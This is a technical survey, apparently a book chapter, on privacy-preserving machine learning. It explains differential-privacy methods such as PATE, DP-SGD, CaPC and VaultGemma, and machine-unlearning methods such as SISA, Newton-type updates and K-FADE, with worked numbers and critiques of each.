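The result can be the whole trained model. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. Training must be randomized, because a procedure that always produced the same model from the same data could meet the condition only by ignoring the data.

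Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that your record was used in training. If δ is negligible, seeing the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure, as *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) also calculates. The limit rises to 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 99.97% at ε = 8. Real attacks may be much less accurate, but at ε = 8 the guarantee no longer rules out near certainty.

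Even a tiny ε does not hide general facts. If a model learns from thousands of patients that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can apply this to a smoker who was never in the data. Privacy losses add up, so researchers speak of a privacy budget, and each use of the data reduces what is left of it.

### PATE: a vote among teachers

Nicolas Papernot's best-known contribution to private learning predates his time at Toronto. He was a doctoral student at Pennsylvania State University and did the work at Google. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, called the method Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, or PATE. It has three steps:

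1. Split the sensitive data into parts that do not overlap, and train a separate "teacher" model on each.
2. Show the teachers an unlabelled input that is not sensitive, and let each vote for a label. Add random noise to the count for each label, and release only the label with the highest noisy count.
3. Train a "student" model on the public inputs and the labels from these votes. Publish the student and keep the teachers secret.

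Suppose 250 teachers classify a handwritten digit, and 200 vote for 7, 30 for 1 and 20 for 9. Your record is in only one teacher's data, so at worst it changes that teacher's vote, making the count 199 to 31 to 20. In the experiments, Laplace noise with a scale of 20 shifted each count up or down by an average of 20 votes. By the paper's formula, the chance that 7 loses is at most 0.18% with the original votes and 0.19% with the changed one, so anyone who sees the label learns almost nothing about you.

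A close vote is more revealing. If 126 teachers vote for 7 and 124 vote for 1, switching one vote produces a tie. Your record could therefore decide the label if there were no noise, but with noise the switch raises the chance of 1 beating 7 from 47.5% to 50%.

Switching a vote lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. With this noise, each change can multiply the probability of a label by at most e^0.05, so each label has an ε of at most 0.1. Simple addition gives an ε of 10 for 100 labels. A standard theorem about repeated queries lowers this to 5.8, and accounting for how lopsided the actual votes were lowers it to 2.04.

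The student is necessary because each answer from the teachers uses up some of the privacy budget, and a public service would have to answer questions indefinitely. The teachers' parameters could also expose their training data, as *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) explains. The student's privacy loss stays fixed however many questions it answers, and the privacy guarantee holds even if an attacker can inspect all its parameters.

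On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the student reached 98.0% accuracy with 100 labels from the teachers. It was more accurate than the noisy votes, which were right about 93% of the time, because it also learned from thousands of unlabelled images. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, it needed 1,000 labels and an ε of 8.19. The reported ε values are slightly too favourable because they depend on the private votes, and publishing them safely would require more noise.

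Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) improved the teachers' voting method in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, while Papernot was still at Penn State and again working at Google. They used Gaussian noise, which produces extreme values less often, and withheld the answer when too few teachers agreed. Answering on a close vote weakens privacy the most and is also the most likely to give a wrong label, so skipping these votes improves both privacy and accuracy. A further version also skips questions where the student's prediction already matches the teachers' answer. The paper also tests a harder task, Glyph, which has 150 kinds of printed symbol and many mislabelled images.

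| Task | Voting method | ε | Student accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Original | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | 2018 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | Original | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | 2018 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Glyph | Original | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | 2018, skipping known answers | 0.84 | 73.2% | 82.2% |

The choice of noise may matter less than it seemed in 2018. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) found that Laplace and Gaussian noise give nearly the same trade-off between privacy and accuracy in PATE. If so, most of the 2018 improvement probably came from choosing which questions to answer.

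### DP-SGD: noise in the gradients

The main alternative puts the noise into training itself. Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, modified ordinary gradient descent in a method now known as DP-SGD. At each step, the computer does the following:

1. It calculates a separate gradient for every example in a random batch.
2. It shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. If the limit is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
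3. It adds the gradients together, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to the limit, and updates the parameters with the result.

The shrinking, or clipping, prevents an unusual record from moving the model much, and the noise hides its remaining influence. *Private Multi-Winner Voting for Machine Learning* (2022) contrasts DP-SGD, which uses some of the privacy budget at every gradient step, with PATE, which uses some for every label. PATE looked clearly better on MNIST, where DP-SGD had reached 97% accuracy at ε = 8, but PATE also had a stronger starting model and extra unlabelled images.

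PATE works with any kind of teacher, but it needs suitable public inputs and enough private data to divide among hundreds of teachers. It is also best suited to tasks with a fixed list of answers. DP-SGD doesn't have these limitations, so it is a more natural choice for training a language model from scratch.

### CaPC: hospitals that cannot share data

At Toronto, Papernot's group adapted PATE for institutions that want to learn from each other's data but cannot pool it. In ordinary PATE, one organisation holds all the data and trains all the teachers. Choquette-Choo, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *CaPC Learning*, gave each institution its own teacher and used cryptography to run the vote. CaPC stands for Confidential and Private Collaborative learning. Suppose a hospital wants a second opinion on a scan:

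1. The hospital encrypts the scan and sends it to the others. Each runs its own model on the encrypted scan, so it never sees the image, and the asking hospital never sees the model.
2. A cryptographic protocol splits each vote into two random-looking numbers that add up to the vote. A vote of 1 might become 738 and −737. The asking hospital gets one number, and an outside party called the privacy guardian gets the other.
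3. The guardian adds up its numbers and includes some noise. The asking hospital adds up its own.
4. The two run a joint computation that reveals the winning label to the asking hospital and nothing to the guardian.

The hospital can then add the labelled scan to its training data. The hospitals can use different types of model because they exchange only labels.

The experiments used ordinary images in place of medical ones. Accuracy rose by 4.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with 50 simulated institutions, and by 1.9 points on SVHN with 250. The gains were larger when institutions had few examples of some classes. Accuracy averaged equally over the classes then rose by up to 9.9 points on CIFAR-10.

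These gains came with an ε of 2 on SVHN but 20 on CIFAR-10. An ε of 20 allows the attacker's odds to grow by a factor of about 485 million. The cryptography still keeps the scans and models confidential, but an ε that large gives the people in the training data almost no formal protection.

CaPC also assumes that everyone follows the protocol and that the guardian does not collude with any hospital. Encrypted computation took 100 to 1,000 times as long as unencrypted computation. Choquette-Choo and colleagues wanted CaPC to work with fewer than 50 institutions, and suggested that each could split its data and train several teachers, which a small group of hospitals would probably need to do.

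### Private examples in prompts

Language models can leak data in a new way. A company can adapt a model to a task without training it, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. If the examples come from customers' records, a user of the service may be able to detect them.

*Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), by Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues, all based in Toronto, showed that it is easy to tell whether an example was in a language model's prompt. They gave a version of GPT-3 a prompt containing one example from a text classification task, then tested that example along with 50 others that were not in the prompt. The attack checked how much probability the model gave to each example's correct label. Over 100 prompts, it achieved an average AUC of 0.84, meaning that the example in the prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen example from outside it 84% of the time, compared with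 50% for guessing.

They proposed two defences. One, PromptDPSGD, learns a "soft prompt", a set of numbers placed before the input, and uses DP-SGD to protect the examples. It trains fewer than 10,000 numbers and leaves the model's 125 million parameters unchanged. At ε = 8, it classified the sentiment of film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 95.6% without privacy. Accuracy fell further, from 82.5% to 75.2%, on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

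PromptPATE is designed for language models that are available only through a company's API. It creates 200 teachers from one model by giving each a prompt containing a different private example. The teachers vote on labels for public sentences, and the best of the newly labelled sentences becomes the example in the final prompt. The method doesn't require training a student model, and about 100 public sentences were enough.

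With a larger version of GPT-3, PromptPATE scored 92.7% on the film reviews at ε = 0.154, compared with 95.2% with a private example in the prompt and 82.0% with no example. The public sentences came from a different collection of film reviews. The score dropped further when the private and public texts differed more. PromptPATE scored 74.6% when it sorted encyclopedia entries using public news articles, compared with 85.6% without privacy and 44.2% with no example.

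The ε is impressively small because all the teachers are the same model with different prompts, so they usually agree, and agreement uses little of the privacy budget. But these are simple classification tasks, and writing a long answer would take many more votes. PromptPATE also sends all 200 private examples to the company that runs the model, so it protects them only from people who use the final prompt.

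### Preempt: hiding details from the model's owner

Preempt treats the company running the model as the adversary. It is designed to run on the user's device and change sensitive details in a prompt before the prompt leaves the device (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2026, *Prϵϵmpt*). David Glukhov, one of the three lead authors, and Papernot are at Toronto, and the other authors are at American universities and a company.

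Preempt uses a recognition model to find the sensitive details, then handles them in one of two ways. For names and identification numbers, it encrypts each one into another of the same form, because the language model can usually answer without the real ones. The social security number 055-46-6168 might become 569-83-4469. When the answer comes back, Preempt restores the originals with a secret key.

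Ages and salaries need different treatment, since advice about retirement depends on them. Preempt replaces these with random values that are probably close to the true ones, under a condition called metric differential privacy:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

Here d is the distance between two possible values, such as two ages. With ε = 1, any output is at most 2.7 times as likely for someone aged 50 as for someone aged 51. For ages 50 and 60, the limit is about 22,000 times, so the method hides an exact age but not whether someone is young or old. Individual fairness, a condition that Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel helped to formulate, likewise limits how differently a system may treat two people based on the distance between them.

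In a longer version of the paper, Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2025) reported how much the changes affected the answers:

- Translations into German and French were almost as good as before.
- In questions about orders and card balances, every answer was correct. With ordinary encryption, which turns a name or number into a random string, accuracy on the order questions fell to 71%.
- Answers about long stories had a similarity score of 0.934 with those the model gave for the original text. Papillon, a rival system that rewrites prompts with a local language model, scored 0.854.
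- In calculations from financial reports, the typical error was 4% at ε = 1 and 40% at ε = 0.1.

The formal guarantee covers only the details that Preempt finds. Preempt found 97% of the sensitive details in the translation test but only 92% of the names in the stories, and the rest went to the company unchanged. It also doesn't hide what the surrounding text reveals. If someone describes their depression to a chatbot, Preempt can change their name and age but will leave the description as it is.

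### Is public data really public?

The best results in private learning usually come from pretraining a model on public data and applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) describes language models fine-tuned this way with only modest losses in quality. On ImageNet, a standard image recognition dataset, private training from scratch reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8, while a model pretrained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

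Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) cite these figures in *Position* and object to calling the second model private. Web data includes personal details that people posted for a limited purpose, or that others posted without asking them. The model can memorise these details, and the privacy guarantee does not cover them. Someone might reasonably ask "if this model is private, why was my data leaked?", and the only answer would be that nobody had considered the data worth protecting. The same objection applies to PromptPATE, which protects the examples in the prompt but not GPT-3's training data.

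Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the benchmarks are very informative. For example, every class in CIFAR-10 appears in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet has already learned most of what it would learn from the "private" data. Medical records may look much less like the web data used for pretraining. And the largest models run only in data centres, so people have to send their private data to another company to use them.

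They suggest pretraining on carefully selected sources or on data whose owners have agreed to its use, and testing on data that is actually sensitive. Another answer is to use differential privacy from the first step of pretraining. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained this way at Google. At its release in September 2025, it was the largest open-weight model (one that anyone can download) trained with differential privacy from the start.

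VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2. When the researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages, it never continued with the original text, even approximately. Earlier Gemma models without differential privacy all showed some memorisation.

But the guarantee applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and a person's details may appear in many sequences. Some documents also entered the training data up to seven times. If a short document has seven copies in separate sequences, the standard bound on ε rises from 2 to 14. This is still far better than pretraining with no privacy protection, but weaker than an ε of 2 for each person.

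### How large can epsilon be?

A more basic objection is that many reported values of ε are too large to guarantee much. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) notes that the inventors of differential privacy consider values up to about 1 safe, while some applications have used more than 50. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that the US Census Bureau used 17.14 for one of its 2020 files, which lets the odds change by a factor of about 28 million. It also quotes the developers of differential privacy, who warn that a large ε can allow "privacy theatre".

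Defenders reply that the formal bound assumes an attacker who knows almost everything else in the dataset. Andrew Lowy and colleagues argued in 2024 that this assumption is unrealistic, and that an ε of 7 or more can still stop existing membership inference attacks. As a rough guide, Google researchers treat values up to 1 as strong and values up to 10 as a practical compromise. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that the field now has enough guidance for choosing ε, and that complaints about it may push organisations towards methods with weaker protection or none.

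The reply is a convincing reason to use DP-SGD even when a small ε is out of reach, but it does not restore the guarantee. People adopted differential privacy because earlier methods, such as removing names, had seemed safe until someone invented a better attack. Resistance to today's attacks is the same kind of evidence those methods had. Judged by the guarantee, PromptPATE's ε of 0.154 is a strong result for the data it covers and VaultGemma's 2 is respectable, while CaPC's 20 on CIFAR-10 should count mainly as a test of the protocol.

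### Private language models in 2025 and 2026

Private pretraining now works, but it produces much weaker models. VaultGemma performs roughly as well as GPT-2, a gap that Google's researchers put at about five years. On easy science questions it scored 51.8%, compared with 51.1% for GPT-2 and 71.3% for Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size as VaultGemma. On trivia questions it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because differential privacy stops a model from learning a fact that appears in only one document.

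Private training also needs very large batches so that the noise averages out. VaultGemma used about 518,000 sequences per step for 100,000 steps, on 2,048 of Google's AI chips.

Research in 2026 has extended to the later stages of training. *DP-RFT* (2026) uses private reinforcement learning to teach a model to write synthetic text that could replace sensitive documents. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) covers the stage where a model learns from people's choices between answers, since those choices can be personal. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines another possible drawback of privacy, which is that a model may make up facts it has not learned.

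## Removing data and knowledge from trained models

Differential privacy keeps each record's effect on a model small but never reduces it to zero, because a model that no record affected would have learned nothing. People who withdraw their consent after training may want their data to have no effect at all. The GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, lets them demand that a company erase their personal data. Unlearning researchers often assume that this right also covers models trained on the data, though this is legally unsettled.

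A trained model does not store its training examples as separate records that can be deleted like rows in a database. The sure way to remove an example is to train a new model without it, which takes about as much computation as training the first one. Researchers in machine unlearning look for ways to use less computation to change a trained model so that chosen data, or the knowledge drawn from it, no longer shapes its outputs.

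### SISA: retraining only part of the system

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, made retraining cheaper by planning for deletion before training starts. Seven of the eight authors were at Toronto, including David Lie and Nicolas Papernot. Their method, SISA, has four parts:

1. **Sharded:** split the training data into shards that do not overlap, so that each record is in exactly one.
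2. **Isolated:** train a separate model on each shard. The models never exchange gradients, so a record can affect only one of them.
3. **Sliced:** divide each shard into slices. Train the model on the first slice and save a checkpoint, which is a copy of its parameters. Then continue training on the first two slices together, save again, and go on until the training includes every slice.
4. **Aggregated:** to answer a query, take a majority vote of the models or average their probabilities.

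To delete a record, the company finds the record's shard and slice, loads the last checkpoint from before that slice entered training, and resumes training without the record. SISA's layout resembles PATE's, but PATE adds noise to hide every record a little, whereas SISA aims to remove a few records completely and adds no noise. Under SISA's definition, a deletion succeeds only if every possible model is exactly as likely as if the company had never had the record.

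#### What a deletion costs

With 20 shards and no slicing, one deletion means retraining one model on 5% of the data. The saving shrinks when a company collects several requests and handles them together. For N records, S shards and K randomly placed requests, the expected number of records to retrain on is

N × [1 − (1 − 1/S)^K] − K

Here (1 − 1/S)^K is the chance that all K requests miss a given shard. With 20 shards and 20 requests, it is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the company has to retrain on about 13 of the 20 shards, or 64% of the data. Sharding is then about 1.6 times faster than full retraining, compared with 20 times for a single request. With 60 requests, about 19 shards need retraining, and sharding saves almost no time. Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit of its usefulness at roughly three requests per shard.

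Slicing reduces average retraining time by at most a factor of 1.5. If the deleted record is in the last slice, only the final stage needs repeating. But nearly every deletion requires repeating the late stages, which take longest because they include all the earlier slices.

#### Speed-ups and accuracy losses

The main tests used 20 shards with 50 slices each and deleted about 0.003% of each dataset:

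| Task | Deletions | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of image) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

The speed-ups fall mainly because the number of deletions rises. By the formula above, sharding alone would give about 3.0, 1.7 and 1.2.

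The accuracy loss comes instead from having too few training images per class. Splitting ImageNet 20 ways leaves each model about 64 images per class, compared with about 3,000 for SVHN. The ImageNet loss is severe because it is measured in top-5 accuracy, a lenient metric that counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes recovered about 4 points.

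Starting from a model pretrained on public images helped more. With 10 shards on CIFAR-100, another image task, top-5 accuracy fell by less than one point. But SISA cannot then delete anything from the public data. Tramèr and colleagues raised a similar objection to private learning, and Bourtoule and colleagues had themselves criticised a rival method for relying on public data without a guarantee.

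"Machine Unlearning" argues that SISA suits large companies, because figures from Google suggest that only about one record in a million attracts a deletion request. But the limit applies to the number of requests per shard, and at that rate a company with a billion records would get about 1,000 requests. It would need more than 300 shards to stay under the limit, or have to process requests more often.

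A company that knows who is likely to ask for deletion can group those people's records in a few small shards. In a simulation with three countries, this reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that people whom a model treats unfairly may be the most likely to ask for deletion, and that grouping their data could make the unfairness worse.

The guarantee also assumes that deletion requests do not depend on the model, but someone may ask for deletion because of what the model revealed about them. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) extends the guarantee to such requests by choosing each shard independently of the others.

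A developer cannot apply SISA to a language model after ordinary training, and 20 models each trained on 5% of the text would probably be much worse than one trained on all of it.

### Editing the parameters directly

Approximate unlearning moves the trained parameters towards the values that retraining would have produced, without retraining. One approach uses influence functions to estimate how deleting a data point would shift the parameters, then applies that shift. When the one-parameter model from before is fitted to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, θ is their mean, 4. Retraining without the 10 would give 2.5. The gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the influence formula estimates that deleting it will shift θ by −6/5, to 2.8.

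A Newton step does better because it uses only the remaining data. At θ = 4, their average gradient is 1.5 and their curvature is 1, so the step subtracts 1.5/1 and lands exactly on the minimum, 2.5, because this loss is a parabola. In a neural network the step would miss the minimum, and some trace of the deleted data would remain. Certified removal, which Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed in 2019, masks the trace with random noise and has a proven guarantee similar to differential privacy, but the proof covers only simple models.

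### Can anyone check that the data is gone?

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, asked what would count as proof of unlearning. Papernot co-authored the paper, which came entirely from Toronto. Researchers often judged approximate unlearning by how close a model's parameters were to those of a model retrained without the data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues objected that different datasets can produce the same parameters, so this closeness does not prove that the data was unlearned.

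Suppose θ is 4 and the next training batch contains 2 and 10. The average gradient is 4 − 6 = −2. A batch of 5 and 7 has the same average gradient, so it would move θ by the same amount. If the person behind the 10 demands deletion, the company can rewrite its records to say that it used 5 and 7. Training without the 10 could have produced the same parameters. If unlearning is defined as closeness to such parameters, the company has unlearned the 10 without changing the model.

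Thudi and colleagues call this forging. In a real network two batches rarely match exactly, but large batches come close because averaging cancels out the differences between examples. If the gradients of single examples have total variance σ², the chance that the average over b examples is more than ε from the true mean is at most

σ² / (b ε²)

Ten times as many examples make this limit ten times smaller. The paper proves that for any error a checker will tolerate, there are datasets the company could replace entirely with other data.

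The experiment used a small network trained on handwritten digits. When a training step had used the image to be deleted, the researchers drew random batches without it and kept the one that produced the most similar update. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting parameters differed from the originals by about 10⁻⁶. When they drew the replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the difference was still below 10⁻⁴.

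Forging is also a problem for methods that do retrain, such as SISA. A company could offer a training log as evidence of retraining, but it could forge that log by taking the one from the original run and replacing the steps that used the deleted record. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning has to be defined as following a particular procedure, and that someone outside the company has to be able to check that the company followed it. Differential privacy is also defined by the training procedure, so ε cannot be determined from a model's parameters.

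#### How far the argument reaches

This is a convincing argument about evidence, but the paper goes too far in saying that forging invalidates all existing approximate methods. Training without a record could produce the same parameters but may be less likely to do so than training with it. SISA's definition compares the probabilities of all the models that a fixed training procedure might produce, and certified removal makes a similar comparison. Leaving the model unchanged would normally fail that test, because random sampling would almost never pick the forged batches. The deleted record also still has an effect, since the company uses its gradient to choose the replacements.

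Thudi and colleagues answer that a company could change how it samples batches until the probabilities match. But that would be a different training procedure, so their answer supports their demand for audits more than their claim about definitions. They also accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees once someone verifies that the company used them.

Others doubt that forging works well in practice. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that the share of possible data points that could serve as forgeries shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2). Here ε is the permitted error, d is the number of dimensions in the data, and r is the number of directions in which data can change with little effect on the gradient. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and d − r = 20, this factor is 10⁻⁶⁰. Forgeries should therefore almost never turn up by chance, but this offers limited reassurance because a dishonest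 company would engineer the data to produce them.

A better reply is that a checker can reject a forgery if its error is too large. Rerunning the same training step on different hardware gives slightly different numbers, so the checker has to tolerate differences of that size. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) counts a forgery as stealthy only if its error stays below the checker's threshold. Thudi and colleagues had already conceded that their attack might not pass every check, and expected an arms race between forgers and checkers.

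They suggested verifiable computation, which uses cryptography to prove that a company ran a stated calculation on stated data. But a company could still pass this check by running the calculation on forged batches. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proves unlearning without revealing the data and adds defences against two published forging attacks, though a new attack might still succeed. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) accepts that comparisons with a retrained model are generally impossible to audit, and instead proposes a statistical test of whether the outputs still depend on the removed information.

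### K-FADE: unlearning dangerous knowledge

Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge from a model without knowing which training documents it came from. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) presents K-FADE, a method for developers in this position who have found unwanted outputs and want to make them less likely. The paper is joint work by the groups of Papernot, Sheila McIlraith and Roger Grosse, and all but one of its seven authors were based in Toronto. Anvith Thudi, one of the two first-named authors, also led the auditability critique, and in keeping with that critique, the paper does not claim to satisfy people who demand deletion.

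The developer supplies a forget set, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and a retain set of ordinary text on which the model should behave as before. Raising the loss on the forget set is easy, but doing it carelessly ruins the model. K-FADE looks for the change in parameters, δ, that raises the forget loss most for a given disturbance to the retain set. It measures the disturbance by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ. For small changes,

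KL divergence ≈ ½ δᵀ G δ

where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, computed on the retain set. The best direction is then G⁻¹ times the gradient of the forget loss, which is the same kind of product that influence functions use. Each step works like this:

1. Approximate G on the retain set with K-FAC or EK-FAC, the compact approximations that Grosse's group uses to trace training data.
2. Average the gradient of the forget loss over part of the forget set.
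3. Multiply this gradient by the inverse of G, with a little damping.
4. Move the parameters in the resulting direction, scaled so that every step disturbs the retain set by about the same amount.

An example with two parameters shows why the inverse helps. Suppose the forget gradient is (1, 1), and the retain set has a curvature of 100 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. To raise the forget loss by 1, plain gradient ascent moves the parameters by (0.5, 0.5), which produces a KL divergence of ½ × (100 × 0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 12.6 on the retain set. K-FADE moves them by about (0.01, 0.99), which raises the forget loss by the same amount but produces a KL divergence of only about 0.5.

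#### Results on hazardous knowledge

The WMDP benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. McKinney and colleagues applied K-FADE to Zephyr, a chatbot with seven billion parameters, in eight steps on a single GPU. They compared it with two earlier methods, RMU and ELM:

| | Original | ELM | RMU | K-FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
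| Biology questions (lower is better) | 64.3% | 29.8% | 30.4% | 30.1% |
| Cybersecurity questions (lower is better) | 44.7% | 27.3% | 27.1% | 27.7% |
| General knowledge | 58.4% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 57.2% |
| Fluency, out of 10 | 7.2 | 6.86 | 6.71 | 6.91 |
| KL divergence on ordinary instructions, × 10⁻² | 0 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 2.9 |

All three methods brought the biology score close to the 25% that guessing would give. K-FADE did better on ordinary instructions, changing the model's answers a little over half as much as RMU did (last row). The researchers had not used those instructions to compute G, so this is a fair test of whether the constraint carries over to other text. K-FADE still does damage near the target, where its model sometimes writes gibberish in response to questions that touch on virology or hacking. The ELM model gave irrelevant replies to requests for simple C programs.

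#### Results on invented authors

TOFU, the other benchmark, starts with a model fine-tuned on facts about invented authors and tests whether an unlearning method can remove the facts about some of those authors. Researchers can compare the result with a model that was never trained on the removed facts. The main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models. A value near 1 means that the test found no difference.

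When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, K-FADE scored 0.85 after a single step. SimNPO, a strong competing method that does not use curvature, scored 0.02. The gap was smaller at 5%, where K-FADE scored 0.87 and SimNPO scored 0.63.

The test measures only how strongly each model favors right answers over wrong ones, and a person could easily tell the K-FADE model from the retrained one. When asked what genre the invented author Hina Ameen writes in, the retrained model confidently guesses horror, while the K-FADE model repeats "Hina" over and over. K-FADE also damaged the model's knowledge of the authors it was supposed to keep. In the 10% test, its answers about them scored 0.52 for overlap with the correct text, compared with 0.98 for the retrained model and 0.44 for SimNPO. K-FADE did much less damage to knowledge of real authors and world facts.

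#### Fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned Zephyr models for 200 steps, which restored nearly all of the lost biology score. K-FADE resisted this recovery best when the models were trained on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but not when they were trained on harmless biology papers. For RMU and ELM, even the Wikipedia articles restored the original score. So little general text is unlikely to have retaught the models virology, so the knowledge was probably still in their parameters.

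A company that keeps control of its model can respond by saving the change K-FADE made and adding it again after each round of fine-tuning. This lowered the biology score again, even for a model fine-tuned on part of the forget set. It doesn't help with open-weight models, since whoever downloads the model has no reason to reapply the change. K-FADE also has no formal guarantee, as its developers acknowledge. The evidence for it is its benchmark results.

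### Objections to Newton-type unlearning

K-FADE is one of a family of methods that divide a gradient by a curvature, and recent papers have found several weaknesses in these methods. The first is that they can take huge steps in flat directions, where the curvature is close to zero. With a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 0.001, a Newton step has length 1,000, far outside the region where the approximation holds. Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?*, found that flat directions make Newton unlearning unreliable in trained networks, including language models. An earlier version, *On Newton’s Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024), reported that the popular remedies still produced huge steps that harmed the model. Their remedy adds a penalty that grows with the cube of the step's length. K-FADE limits each step by its predicted effect on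 the retain set, but movement in flat directions barely changes that prediction, so K-FADE relies on damping to limit it.

*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) describes another problem, which affects models large enough to fit their training data perfectly. The original model and the retrained one both minimise the loss on the retained data, so the gradient of that loss contains no information about how to get from one to the other. This matters more for methods that try to imitate retraining than for those that aim to make an output unlikely. For the latter purpose, K-FADE uses a loss that does not flatten out as the model becomes confident.

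The order of training causes trouble too. Developers usually train a chatbot in several stages, and *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that an unlearning method for such a model cannot have all of these properties:

- It works without knowing the model's training history.
- It uses gradients from the forget set only.
- It gives the same result as retraining.

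The theorem does not apply to K-FADE because K-FADE also uses a retain set. According to the paper, this approach becomes harder as models gain more abilities, since the retain set has to cover everything the model should still be able to do.

Even a good retain set cannot always prevent damage. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) proves that once the gradients of the forget and retain sets are aligned beyond a certain point, any update that forgets enough must also harm what the model should keep. The proof holds for a version that accounts for curvature. It could explain the TOFU result, because the model learned about the fictional authors to forget and those to keep from the same fine-tuning data, and its knowledge of both probably depends on many of the same parameters.

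Real deletion requests arrive one after another, and *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) says that errors build up as each Newton-type update moves the parameters further. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) also studies this problem, and distinguishes systems that may keep a hidden, unpublished model between deletions from those that must discard it. Requests are also not a random sample of the data (a forget set of only virology papers is an extreme case), and *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that the guarantees of Newton methods can fail for this reason.

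Other work supports Newton methods. Earlier research concluded that one Newton step is not enough to remove even a single data point from certain models with many parameters. Pandey et al. (2026), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, attribute this to a poorly chosen definition of certification and conclude that one step is enough under a better one. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) proves that a Newton method needs far fewer steps than gradient descent to reach high precision. These proofs depend on assumptions about the loss that large neural networks do not generally meet, so they support Newton steps for simpler models, but the objections to K-FADE still mostly apply.

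### Suppressing an output is not deleting data

Researchers use the term "unlearning" both for SISA, which removes data, and for K-FADE, which makes outputs less likely. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that using one term for both misleads policymakers. The authors include computer scientists and lawyers. Papernot is one of them, but his listed affiliation is Google DeepMind, so the paper is not strictly Toronto work.

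If a law requires a company to remove someone's data, blocking the model's outputs probably won't be enough, because the information may still be in the parameters. Results from fine-tuning K-FADE models support this concern. In other cases, blocking may be enough. In 2019, for example, the EU's highest court required Google to respond to requests to be forgotten by hiding certain search results in Europe, without necessarily deleting the underlying data.

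Removing training data does not reliably prevent a model from producing a particular output. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, but it can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own photographs of the character. A model might also infer someone's illness from the records of similar patients, even if it was never trained on that person's record. And if a user puts the removed information in the prompt, the model can reason about it as if it had never been removed.

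Dangerous knowledge is especially hard to separate from harmless knowledge. Bogen and colleagues note that a model could work out formulas for toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, and that removing all high-school chemistry would make the model useless to students. Whether an answer is dangerous also depends on what the user already knows and plans to do.

They recommend treating unlearning as one tool among several and judging each method against a specific law. They also think courts should ask whether a company made reasonable efforts, since perfect results are unlikely soon. That standard is realistic, but it makes audits more important, because a company could claim to have deleted data when it had only added a filter, and outsiders wouldn't know. For a large language model, the only dependable way to honour an erasure request is still to leave the person's data out of the next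 training run.

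## Proving who trained a model and on what data

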